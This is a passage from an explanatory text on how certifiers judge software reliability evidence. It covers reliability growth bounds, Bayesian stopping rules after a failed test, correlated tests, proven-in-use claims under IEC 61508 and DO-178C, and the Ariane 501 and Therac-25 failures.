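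The number of faults a developer has fixed is a poor measure of improvement. Fixing forty faults found by reading the code may hardly change the failure rate, because most of them might never have caused a failure in the system's lifetime. Fixing faults that caused failures in a test usually helps more, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. For the same reason, the gains shrink as testing goes on.

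### A worst case for the faults that remain

The methods so far fit a trend to past failures, and that trend may not continue. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield instead asked how bad a program's remaining faults could be if it has already run for a long time and its developer has removed each fault as soon as it caused a failure.

Consider one fault that causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it has caused no failure by time T, and so is still there, is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the program's failure rate at that time is its rate multiplied by its chance of survival:

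expected contribution = λe^(−λT)

This is small if λ is very large, because the fault has almost certainly caused a failure and gone. It is also small if λ is very small, because a fault that almost never causes failures does little harm. The worst case lies in between, when λ is exactly 1/T, and the contribution is then 1/(eT). If the program started with N faults, their combined contribution cannot be more than N times as much:

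expected failure rate after time T ≤ N/(eT)

If a mower's software started with 20 faults, its expected failure rate after 1,000 hours would be at most 0.0074 per hour, or one failure every 136 hours. After 10,000 hours it would be at most a tenth of that. The calculation does not use the number of failures that testers saw, so a fixed failure affects the result only if it changes the certifier's estimate of how many faults the software started with. If testers have already found 25 different faults, for example, the estimate of 20 was too low.

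Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures, that the conditions of use stay the same, and that the developer finds and corrects each fault the first time it causes a failure. They also consider what happens when these assumptions do not hold. If the developer needs three failures to diagnose each fault, their bound is roughly three times as high. If a fix replaces one fault with another, the new fault has had less time to cause a failure, but this matters less the longer the program runs.

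A change in the conditions of use can undermine the bound more seriously. If some faults cause failures only on slopes, a mower's hours on flat lawns provide no evidence about them. When the mower is first used on a slope, T is effectively zero for those faults and the failure rate may jump. The bound holds again only after the mower has spent enough time on slopes. A developer who wants credit for a long record therefore has to show that it includes the conditions in which customers will use the system.

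Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of failure records. One came from PODS, an experiment in which testers ran three programs on the same inputs and investigated every disagreement between them. The programs contained 31 known faults. Most intervals between failures were longer than the bound implied, but one was far shorter, and the failure that ended it came from a fault that a correction had introduced. Later failures were not much affected. In records from a telephone exchange, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times as long as the bound implied, although it fell after extensive use, apparently when new installations exposed faults that earlier ones had not.

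These comparisons support the theory, but a certifier's task is harder. For the PODS programs, Bishop and Bloomfield set N to the number of faults already known, and for the telephone exchange they used the known number plus 50%. A certifier would have to estimate N before most of the faults had appeared, perhaps from the size of the program. If the estimate were half the true number, the bound would be half as high as it should be.

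The bound is usually pessimistic, however, because it can be reached only if all the faults cause failures equally often. When the failure rates are as uneven as those in Adams's records, only a few faults are near the worst case at any one time. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the bound is about four times too high. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cites research suggesting that the rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve, and uses this to derive a less pessimistic bound.

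### Fixing faults in service

Even if only one fault remained, the system would have to run for about 370 million hours before the simple bound fell to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the figure Littlewood gives for aircraft flight control. No developer can test for that long, but a large fleet might accumulate the hours in service. Bishop estimates that the world's civil jets fly about 50 million hours a year, so they would reach the total in a little over seven years if they all carried the same software.

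Bishop argues that a certifier should count the failures a fault will cause before someone removes it, instead of assuming that it will cause them forever. If each attempt at a fix succeeds with probability p, a fault will cause 1/p failures on average, so N faults will cause at most N/p. In his example, an aircraft system has one dangerous fault, and investigators have only a one in ten chance of fixing it after each failure because they have to reconstruct what happened from flight recordings. The fault would cause about ten failures over the life of the fleet. If other safeguards prevent an accident in 999 failures out of 1,000, the expected number of accidents is 0.01.

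Bishop's estimate assumes that the operator grounds the whole fleet after every failure until the attempt at a fix is complete. If the aircraft keep flying for the three months that a fix takes, the estimate roughly doubles, to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Over five years of sales, that would still be about 1.3 accidents per billion hours of operation, compared with about 100 without any fixes.

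The argument is ethically difficult because the system's first users bear more of the risk. Bishop acknowledges this, and says that regulators and safety standards did not accept such arguments when he was writing. He proposes using it as a second line of defence behind a claim that the critical software has no dangerous faults. This seems right, because a plan to learn from accidents is a poor reason to certify a system. But a certifier who has other grounds for confidence may reasonably ask how quickly the developer could diagnose a failure and whether the developer would stop the fleet in the meantime.

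### Forecasting failures of driverless cars

Driverless cars are a harder test for growth models, because their developers keep changing software that relies on machine learning. These changes may violate the models' assumption that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. For example, training a car to recognise cyclists better may alter how it responds to pedestrians. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, examined whether the models could still make useful forecasts.

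Zhao's team used records from 51 months of public road tests by Waymo, the driverless car company. These included 528 disengagements, in which control passed from the car to its human driver. Because Waymo had reported only monthly totals, the team placed the disengagements at random points within each month and repeated the analysis to check whether the placement affected the results. After each disengagement, they used several growth models, including Duane's, to forecast the distance to the next one, then compared each forecast with the actual distance.

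The models' forecasts differed, and most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. They failed checks such as whether about half of the disengagements came sooner than the predicted median distance. Zhao's team then recalibrated the models, using each one's past errors to adjust its next forecast. This removed much of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together. After the 400th disengagement, four of the recalibrated models gave similar forecasts, which were also more accurate than those of the one that remained more optimistic. Their best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

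This is a reasonable success for short-term forecasting, and it shows that a certifier should not accept a forecast from a single growth model without checking how accurate its earlier forecasts were. It does not show that the cars had become safer at the same rate. Zhao's team warn that a fall in disengagements is not a measure of safety, and that treating it as one would encourage companies to reduce disengagements instead of danger. A safety driver who has come to trust the car may also intervene less often or too late, which would improve the record while increasing the risk.

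Zhao and colleagues also conclude that growth models are unsuitable for deciding whether a system meets a requirement that serious failures be very rare. Their main reason applies to any record of failure and repair. The certifier needs to know about the latest version, and the change that produced it may not have followed the trend. If a developer's first 50 fixes each made a mower slightly safer and the 51st disabled its blade stop, a growth curve would keep predicting improvement until the blade stop failed in use.

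### Growth curves as evidence for a certifier

The Department of Defense is more optimistic. Its handbook suggests that tracking reliability growth throughout development could improve a system's chance of passing a final demonstration test, or even replace the test. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because weapons programmes often have much less demanding requirements. One plan in the handbook allots about 30,000 hours of testing to a system that must run for 65 hours between failures, which is more than 400 times as long. With that much data, a growth curve can show fairly well whether fixes are working. Zhao's team use a rate for American human drivers of about one fatal event in 92 million miles, and a test 400 times as long would cover more than 36 billion miles.

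Even in weapons programmes, the handbook separates demonstrated figures, which come from the system's performance in a test, from projected figures, which also include credit for untested fixes. Projected figures therefore depend on the judgement used to set the fix effectiveness factors. The handbook describes planned growth curves as "only targets", which a system will reach only if the developer makes enough effective fixes.

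The National Research Council's panel also treats growth as a way of managing development. It wants the Pentagon to state the expected pattern of growth before inviting bids, and to use intermediate targets when deciding whether a system should move to the next stage. The targets should allow for the small size of the tests, so that a good system does not fail because of bad luck. Using a growth curve this way is easier to defend than using it as proof of safety, because later tests can still reveal a misjudgement made at an intermediate stage.

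A certifier usually has no later test to rely on, so a developer who submits a reliability growth curve should also report how long the system has run since the last fix, under what conditions, and what failures occurred. Suppose a developer tests a mower for 5,000 hours but changes the steering software 20 hours before the end. The certifier then has 5,000 hours of evidence about how the developer finds and fixes faults, but only 20 hours of direct evidence about the steering software that customers will use.

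## How long must a repaired system run without failure before it passes?

If a developer repairs a system during its final test, the certifier must decide how much more testing to require. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated this for systems that must pass a test without failure. In their main example, a new system needs 4,602 consecutive successes. A system that has failed once needs between 2,033 and about 9,700 after the repair, depending on when it failed and how the certifier states the requirement.

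### A test for reactor protection software

The example came from discussions about a nuclear reactor whose main protection system relied on software. The utility offered to use statistical testing to show the regulator that the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) was no worse than 1 in 1,000. This testing was separate from the licensing process, which rested on qualitative arguments. The target was modest because the plant had other defences, including a simple secondary system that used no software.

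A demand was a set of sensor readings that should make the system shut the reactor down and keep it safe. The utility had a simulator that could generate demands in the same proportions as in real operation. The utility would run about 5,000 of them, and the system would pass if it handled every one correctly. If it failed any, the developer would have to remove the fault, because the regulator would not accept software with a known fault, however good the rest of its record.

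The regulator proposed to treat the repaired software as new and set the same test again. This seemed conservative because it gave the developer no credit for the successful demands before the failure. Littlewood and Wright objected that it also ignored the failure itself, and an early failure might be a sign of poor development practices or an overly complex system.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) also say in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that testers must start again after any failure. But they add that a program that failed ten times in 10,000 hours is likely to reveal more faults in the next 10,000, even though all ten failures have been fixed. They say a program that ran for the same time without failure deserves much more confidence. This supports Littlewood and Wright's objection, because a certifier who restarts the count treats the two programs alike once each has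 passed the same final test.

### The length of the first test

Littlewood and Wright start from a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the pfd is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule then reduces the weight on each possible pfd in proportion to this chance, so high values quickly become implausible. After n successes and no failures, the assessor's confidence that the pfd is below a limit p₀ is:

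confidence = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the confidence reaches 99% when n is 4,602. Conventional statistics, which uses no prior, gives 4,603. The number required is roughly inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 46,000 demands.

The same approach works for systems that run continuously. To show with 99% confidence that a mower leaves the lawn less than once in 1,000 hours, the developer would have to run it for about 4,605 hours without a departure.

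### The length of the next test

If the system fails once during the test, the weight on each possible pfd is also multiplied by the pfd itself, because a system with a low pfd was unlikely to fail. A pfd of 1 in 100,000, for example, loses 99% of its weight relative to a pfd of 1 in 1,000. The total number of demands then has to rise from 4,602 to 6,635 to restore 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000.

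The demands before the failure count towards this total, so the length of the next test depends on when the failure happened. If the system fails on the first demand, the repaired version must handle another 6,634 without failing. If it fails on demand 1,000, the next test is 5,635 demands long. A failure on demand 2,033 leads to a test of 4,602, the same as the original, and one on the very last demand leads to a test of only 2,033. (Littlewood and Wright's own illustration contains a slip. For a failure on demand 1,200 they give 5,335 further demands, but 6,635 − 1,200 is 5,435.)

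The first failure adds 2,033 demands to the required total, and demands already run count toward that total. An early failure leaves a longer test ahead than a late one because fewer demands have been run. A second failure raises the total to 8,402, and a third to 10,041.

Because only the totals matter, testers can also run the demands in a convenient order. For the reactor, it was easier to run all the demands of one type together, such as those caused by pipe breaks. Testers who do this must finish the whole batch even if it contains a failure, because sorting the demands can change which failure comes first. If the system fails on one of the 4,602 demands, the next batch contains 2,033.

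### A stricter requirement

Littlewood and Wright were not satisfied with this rule. Being 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the requirement doesn't limit how much higher. They thought a regulator would rather know how likely the system was to work throughout some future period.

This leads to a different rule. After N demands without failure, the uniform prior gives the following chance that the next m demands will also be free of failure:

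chance of m more successes = (N + 1) / (N + 1 + m)

After 4,602 successes, the chance of another 46 is 4,603/4,649, or about 99%. A regulator could make this the requirement, and the first test would be exactly as long as before. But if one of the N demands was a failure, the chance falls to:

chance of m more successes = (N + 1) / (N + 1 + m) × N / (N + m)

The two fractions are almost equal, so each must be about 99.5% for their product to be 99%. That takes roughly twice as many demands, 9,229 in total. The table compares this prediction rule with the earlier rule, based on a pfd limit, and with the regulator's proposal.

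| First failure on demand | Next test if the software counts as new | Next test under the pfd rule | Next test under the prediction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the prediction rule, a first failure always makes the next test longer than the original, even if the failure comes on the last demand. The increase is greater if the regulator's prediction covers more future demands. After 4,602 successes, there is an 82% chance of another 1,000 successes in a row, and restoring that chance after one failure takes 9,681 demands in total.

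Littlewood and Wright say that under the prediction rule each test will be longer than the one before, but this is not always true after a second or later failure. If a system fails on the first demand and then on the last of the next 9,228, the third test is only 4,626 demands long. Still, no retest is ever shorter than the original 4,602 demands, even when the failure comes late. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule for safety-critical systems, and for this reason it does seem the better choice.

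### The chance of passing by luck

The regulator's proposal has another weakness if the number of attempts is unlimited. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 does not meet the requirement, but it has about a 1% chance of completing 4,602 demands without failing. If the developer's repairs never change the pfd, the chance of at least one pass in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The record of a passing attempt would show 4,602 successes, just as it would for a good system that passed on its first attempt.

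Littlewood and Wright's rules reduce how much a second attempt raises such a system's overall chance of passing. The increase is almost one percentage point if the regulator treats the repaired software as new, about 0.6 points under the pfd rule, and about 0.05 under the prediction rule. The total testing required keeps rising as failures accumulate, and a bad system may never pass.

Passing after several attempts is more convincing if the repairs improved the system, but the certifier cannot tell from the final run alone whether the system improved or passed by luck. The certifier therefore needs to know how many attempts the developer made, including those that ended after a few demands.

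### Good and bad repairs

Both rules treat the pfd as unchanged by the repair. Under the pfd rule, a system that fails once needs 6,635 demands whether or not the developer fixes the fault. This may seem unfair to a developer who has found and removed a serious fault. The projection methods used in weapons programmes would give partial credit for the repair.

Littlewood and Wright defend the assumption on the grounds that nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the probability of failure on demand, and that it may have contributed very little. This caution seems justified for a reactor protection system, where an accident would be far worse than having to run a few thousand more simulated demands. It would be harder to defend for a product whose tests are slow and whose failures do little harm.

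A repair can also make the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that a long run without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence that a fix has done none. Littlewood and Wright admit that they left this possibility out of their rules because it would be difficult to model.

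The omission matters most for the pfd rule. Suppose a system fails on demand 4,602 and the repair introduces a new fault that raises the pfd to 1 in 1,000. The repaired version has a 13% chance of passing the next test, which is only 2,033 demands long. Under the regulator's proposal, which treats the repaired version as a new system, the chance would be 1%. The proposal gives better protection against a bad repair after a late failure, while the pfd rule makes better use of the evidence from an early one. A certifier who uses the pfd rule could get both benefits by never accepting a retest shorter than the original test. Under the prediction rule, retests are already never shorter than the original.

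### When test results are not independent

The calculations also assume that each demand is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Littlewood and Wright thought this reasonable for a reactor, because real demands are far apart and the system restarts after each one. Other systems may fail in clusters. A driverless car, for instance, may make several mistakes in a row when it enters fog.

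*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a simple model of clustering with two parameters, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the chance that one failure is followed by another. Suppose a system has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, but its failures come in runs of five on average. A new run then begins only about once in 5,000 demands, so in this model the system has about a 40% chance of getting through 4,602 demands without failure, compared with 1% if its failures were independent. In the most extreme case of clustering, the system either passes every test or fails every test.

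An assessor will rarely know how strong the clustering is, so Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference to derive the worst conclusion consistent with the few beliefs the assessor can defend. In their second paper on the subject, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2023), they show that a growing record of success can eventually reduce confidence in a system.

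As a simplified example, suppose the requirement is a pfd no worse than 1 in 10,000. Before testing, an assessor gives a 75% chance that the pfd is 1 in 100,000, well within the requirement, and a 24% chance that it is just over 1 in 10,000. The remaining 1% is the chance that the pfd is also just over the limit but the test cannot reveal the failures, for example because it includes only easy demands or because the program that checks the answers fails to catch wrong ones.

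| Tests without failure | Confidence that the system meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 96% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

At first, confidence rises because each success makes it less likely that the system is bad in a way testing would reveal. But even a system with a 1 in 100,000 probability of failure on demand should fail about ten times in a million tests. If it never fails, the more likely explanation is that the test is defective.

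A failure can then be reassuring, because it shows that the test can reveal failures. If the system fails once in 500,000 tests, the assessor in this example can be almost certain that it meets the requirement. Salako and Zhao's full analysis is less favourable, because the results might still be partly correlated, and each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Even so, in their example of a driverless car, confidence after a few failures can eventually approach certainty, while confidence after a perfect record eventually falls. This happens only if the assessor had good enough grounds for confidence at the start, and with weaker grounds, no amount of further success may be enough.

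The result also depends on the assessor ruling out fault-free software. If the 75% were confidence that the software had no faults, a million successes would be what the assessor expected, and confidence would keep rising towards about 99%. Fault-free software is plausible in a very simple protection system, but hardly in a car that uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians.

Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can change the conclusion. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is sure the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below about 1 in 21,000, but one who sees a 0.35% chance of positive correlation can claim only that it is below 1 in 10.

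These are worst cases, and a certifier would do better to look for direct evidence that the test works than to hope for failures. A failed prototype could help, because a test that catches the prototype's known failures is less likely to be defective, although it might still miss other kinds of failure.

### When the conditions change

Tests may also differ in difficulty. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises using a single accident probability for every mile a driverless car travels, because the risk varies with traffic and weather. He constructs examples in which a car has no accidents, yet the assessor becomes more pessimistic.

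This could happen if the test shows that difficult conditions are more common than the assessor thought. Suppose an assessor believes that a mower leaves the lawn once in 100 hours on slopes and almost never on flat ground, and expects it to spend a tenth of its time on slopes. The assessor therefore estimates one departure in 1,000 hours overall. If a short trial in customers' gardens shows that mowers spend half their time on slopes, the estimate should rise to nearly one in 200 hours, even if no mower left the lawn during the trial.

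Daniels and Tudor make the more basic objection that software does not have the same chance of success each time it runs, because it may store information from earlier runs. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter at every run and gives a wrong answer when the counter returns to zero. It could work 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run. By Littlewood and Wright's formula, those successes would have justified 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand below about 1 in 14,000.

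If testers restarted the program before each demand, they would never find this fault, however many demands they ran. The certifier would need other evidence, such as a review of everything the software stores between demands. The objection is a good reason not to rely on a statistical test alone, but such a test can still be useful for a system that restarts between demands in service, or for one that testers also run for long periods without restarting.

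### Incomplete and incorrect records

Any calculation of this kind depends on a complete test record. If a system fails once in 4,602 demands and nobody notices, the certifier will report 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, when the true record supports only about 94%. To reach 99%, the developer would have needed to run at least another 2,033 demands.

A record can also be correct but leave out important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that decides whether a driverless car may continue or needs an intervention. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. The paper examines what happens if the record contains the number of failures but not their type.

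Taking account of the type of failure makes no difference if the system has never failed, but it can matter enormously after one failure. In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, fails once, and then has to run without failure until the assessor regains 95% confidence. This takes roughly 10 trillion decisions in all if the assessor takes account of the type of failure, about a thousand times as many as if the assessor ignores it. With weaker assumptions about the monitor, the assessor can never regain the lost confidence.

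A monitor can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm, and it may be much less prone to one type of failure than the other. Suppose a mower's obstacle detector misses a dog. An assessor who knows only that the detector failed may conclude that even good detectors fail occasionally. But a good detector might fail almost entirely by stopping for shadows and hardly ever miss an animal. If so, the missed dog is much stronger evidence that this detector is bad than the bare fact that it failed.

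These are again worst-case figures, and they depend on what the assessor believed beforehand about each type of failure. If the record omits the types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the least favourable. This does not help if the record gives the wrong type or counts a failure as a success, because they assume the entries are correct. The easiest remedy for a certifier is to require the developer to record the details of each failure when it happens.

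### Very low failure rates

Even with perfect records and independent tests, some reliability requirements would take far too long to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To show with 99% confidence that the system meets the requirement, they would have to test for more than four times as long without a failure.

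Reliability growth models do not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one program's failure record to the required level and calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take about 340,000 years.

Testing is more practical if a system acts rarely and testers can simulate each demand quickly. For a system that receives one input a day, Butler and Finelli calculate that the 1.14 million years of testing would fall to 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that this is optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work for each input and testers have to check the answers. Flight control software gains little from this because it processes ten or more inputs every second.

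Very strict requirements can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many such systems. But a system might meet the requirement without anyone being able to show that it does. They conclude that testing, growth models and evidence of good engineering practice cannot establish such low failure rates for complex software, even in combination.

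Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that their main conclusion still holds, but that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers have made much longer tests possible. For example, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to achieve a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁹. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion demands without failure. If each simulated demand took one second, a thousand computers could run them all in less than two months. The main doubt would then be whether the simulator produced realistic demands and whether the checking program recognised every failure.

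When the evidence falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that the authority could refuse to allow the system into use, allow it with limited confidence that it is safe enough, or set a less strict requirement for the first years of operation. They argue that this would properly make the decision a social and political one about how much risk is acceptable, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

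## When does evidence about an old version count for a new one?

A developer who cannot test a new version for long enough may offer the record of an older one. If a mower has worked for a million hours without hurting anyone, that should be some evidence that its successor is safe. But the record counts only as far as the certifier has reason to believe that the new version will be no worse in the conditions where people will use it. A small doubt about this can outweigh an excellent record, at least until the new version has passed some tests of its own.

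### Proven-in-use arguments

A component is "proven in use" if its record in earlier service shows that it is safe. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows this argument for components whose makers did not follow the standard. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) warns that the requirements are very demanding. The user needs a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, a record of hours in use, evidence that the new application is comparable, and records of firmware revisions. Without the revision records, nobody can tell which version the failure data came from.

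According to the IEC's explanation, reproduced in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, the new conditions of use must be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the old ones. If they differ at all, the developer has to show by analysis and testing that undiscovered design faults are unlikely enough. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, read the standard more strictly, as requiring an identical system in identical conditions. They suggest that this is too harsh, because a small change usually makes old evidence only a little less relevant. There is less room for interpretation about the software itself. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* takes the standards to require exactly the same program and processor chip, which would rule out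 retraining a learned controller.

An assessor can wrongly judge a new use "sufficiently close" to an old one, as Ladkin (2013) shows in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* with an invented temperature sensor. A hundred of these sensors run for a total of half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The supplier then fits newer support chips, because the old ones are no longer made, and sells the sensor to a plant that is extremely hot and corrosive for a few hours every day. The old plants reached such conditions only occasionally, and then shut down. In the new plant, the chips repeatedly raise four error signals at once until the error log overflows and the software crashes. This happens about once a fortnight, although the requirement allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (more than eleven years). The assessor had judged the two uses similar because both were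 within the sensor's specification.

Ladkin wanted IEC to tighten the conditions for claiming that software is "proven in use". Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, replies to a message in which Ladkin describes a German committee's draft, which aimed to ensure that the recorded and proposed uses had the same statistical properties. Loebl had met the problem while reviewing a company's claim that its software was fit for new American power reactors because it had run for decades without failure. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a later technical specification, covers proven-in-use claims for reused software only at the lower two of IEC 61508's four safety integrity levels.

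In aviation the equivalent argument is called product service history. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, allows a developer to offer it in place of some of the usual evidence. The developer must show, among other things, that the software was under proper version control, that users reported problems effectively and that the earlier environment was relevant. But the standard gives no method for converting trouble-free hours into a failure rate, because its writers did not trust the methods available. Daniels and Tudor, who share this distrust, reported in 2022 that industry was pressing for off-the-shelf and open-source software to qualify through service history. They argued that a service record applies only to the version it was collected on, running on the same hardware and used in the same way.

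### How long the record must be

Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from an advisory annex to IEC 61508. It shows how much operation without failure is needed for 95% confidence at each safety integrity level, with separate columns for systems that act only when called on and systems that work continuously.

| Level | Permitted probability of failure on demand | Demands without failure | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
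|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

For 99% confidence, the record has to be about 50% longer. Each figure in the table is a record long enough to support the strict end of its band. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* suggests a reason for using the strict end, which is that a component is only one part of a safety function and should use only part of the permitted risk. Ladkin's sensor, with half a million hours, would fall short of the table's figure for SIL 1 but would satisfy the lenient end of the band, which takes 300,000 hours. A longer record from the old plants would not have exposed the problem, because those plants always shut down before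 the log could overflow.

Other standards call for much less. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a European railway standard that recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for SIL 3 and SIL 4, without explaining the figures. A million hours without failure gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 per million hours. That is thirty times the highest rate allowed for SIL 3, so the recommendation makes sense only if the argument rests mostly on other evidence.

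ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, has its own levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a component needs an observed incident rate below one per billion hours for ASIL D and below ten per billion hours for ASIL C. The standard requires only 70% confidence, which takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident for ASIL D. A million cars that each drove 400 hours a year would accumulate this in three years. But a component whose true rate was exactly at the limit would have a 30% chance of going that long without an incident, compared with 5% under the IEC figures.

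A failure does not necessarily end the claim. Analog Devices gives the formula behind the hours in both standards:

required hours = target average time between failures × χ²/2

The value of χ² comes from a statistical table and rises with the confidence required and the number of failures. If the target is one failure in 10 million hours at 95% confidence, the developer needs 30 million hours with no failures, 47 million with one and 63 million with two. Some engineers refuse to let more hours offset a failure caused by a design fault, and insist that the developer fix the cause and start the record again. Analog Devices replies that it is often hard to tell whether a failure in the field came from a design fault or a worn-out part. The formula also assumes that the component stayed the same throughout, so it cannot justify combining the hours before a fix with the hours after it.

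### Ariane 501 and the Therac-25

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which tracked the rocket's position and movement, came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The official inquiry found that the software had tried to store a value related to horizontal velocity as a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the system shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down moments earlier for the same reason. Ariane 5 did not need the failed calculation after liftoff.

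*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats the reuse of Ariane 4 equipment on Ariane 5 as a case of mistaken belief that the new environment was no harder on the equipment than the old one. The Ariane 4 flights provided no evidence about velocities that Ariane 4 never reached, and a hundred more successful flights would have added none. A certifier can check for this problem without statistics by asking for the range of each input in the old record and a simulation that shows whether the new use goes outside it.

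The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had reused software from earlier models, including the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent hardware that prevented the beam from firing when the machine was set up wrongly, but the Therac-25 left much more of this protection to software. In their 1993 investigation, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported that a fault behind some of the overdoses had also been present in the Therac-20, where it blew fuses but the hardware protected the patient.

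The Therac-20's record therefore covered the software and hardware together, and it provided very little evidence of how the software would behave alone. There were no overdoses to count, but a count of blown fuses might have revealed the fault. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) describes this as a general weakness of proven-in-use arguments. Redundancy makes the typical failure less serious, and people rarely report failures that did no harm, then treat the absence of reports as evidence of safety. Before a developer removes a safeguard, the certifier should ask how often it has acted.

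### Learning about a developer from its other products

Sometimes the new system shares no code with the old ones but comes from the same developer and process. For this case, Littlewood and colleagues describe the two-stage Bayesian model, which has advocates in the nuclear industry. It treats each product's failure rate as a draw from the distribution of failure rates that the process tends to produce. Nobody knows that distribution, so the assessor starts with beliefs about it, updates them with the records of the earlier products, and uses the result as the prior for the new product's failure rate.

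In a simplified example with invented figures, a developer's process is equally likely to be good or poor. A good process produces safe mowers 90% of the time, and a poor process does so 30% of the time. Before seeing any record, the assessor gives the next mower a 60% chance of being safe.

| Earlier mowers | Chance that the process is good | Chance that the next mower is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
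| One safe | 75% | 75% |
| One unsafe | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Three safe | 96% | 88% |
| Three unsafe | 0.3% | 30% |

The chance that the developer's next mower is safe never exceeds 90%, however many safe mowers it has made, because even a good process sometimes produces an unsafe one. The earlier mowers are evidence about the process, but only tests of the new mower can show whether it is one of the unsafe ones.

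Littlewood and colleagues see two main drawbacks. The assessor has to state a probability for every possible quality of process, which is harder than stating beliefs about one system. The products also have to be similar enough to belong together, which is hard to show for software, especially if the developer's earlier customers were in other industries. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* requires the assessor to state fewer beliefs. It uses the failure-free operation of several earlier products to support a claim that the next one has no faults.

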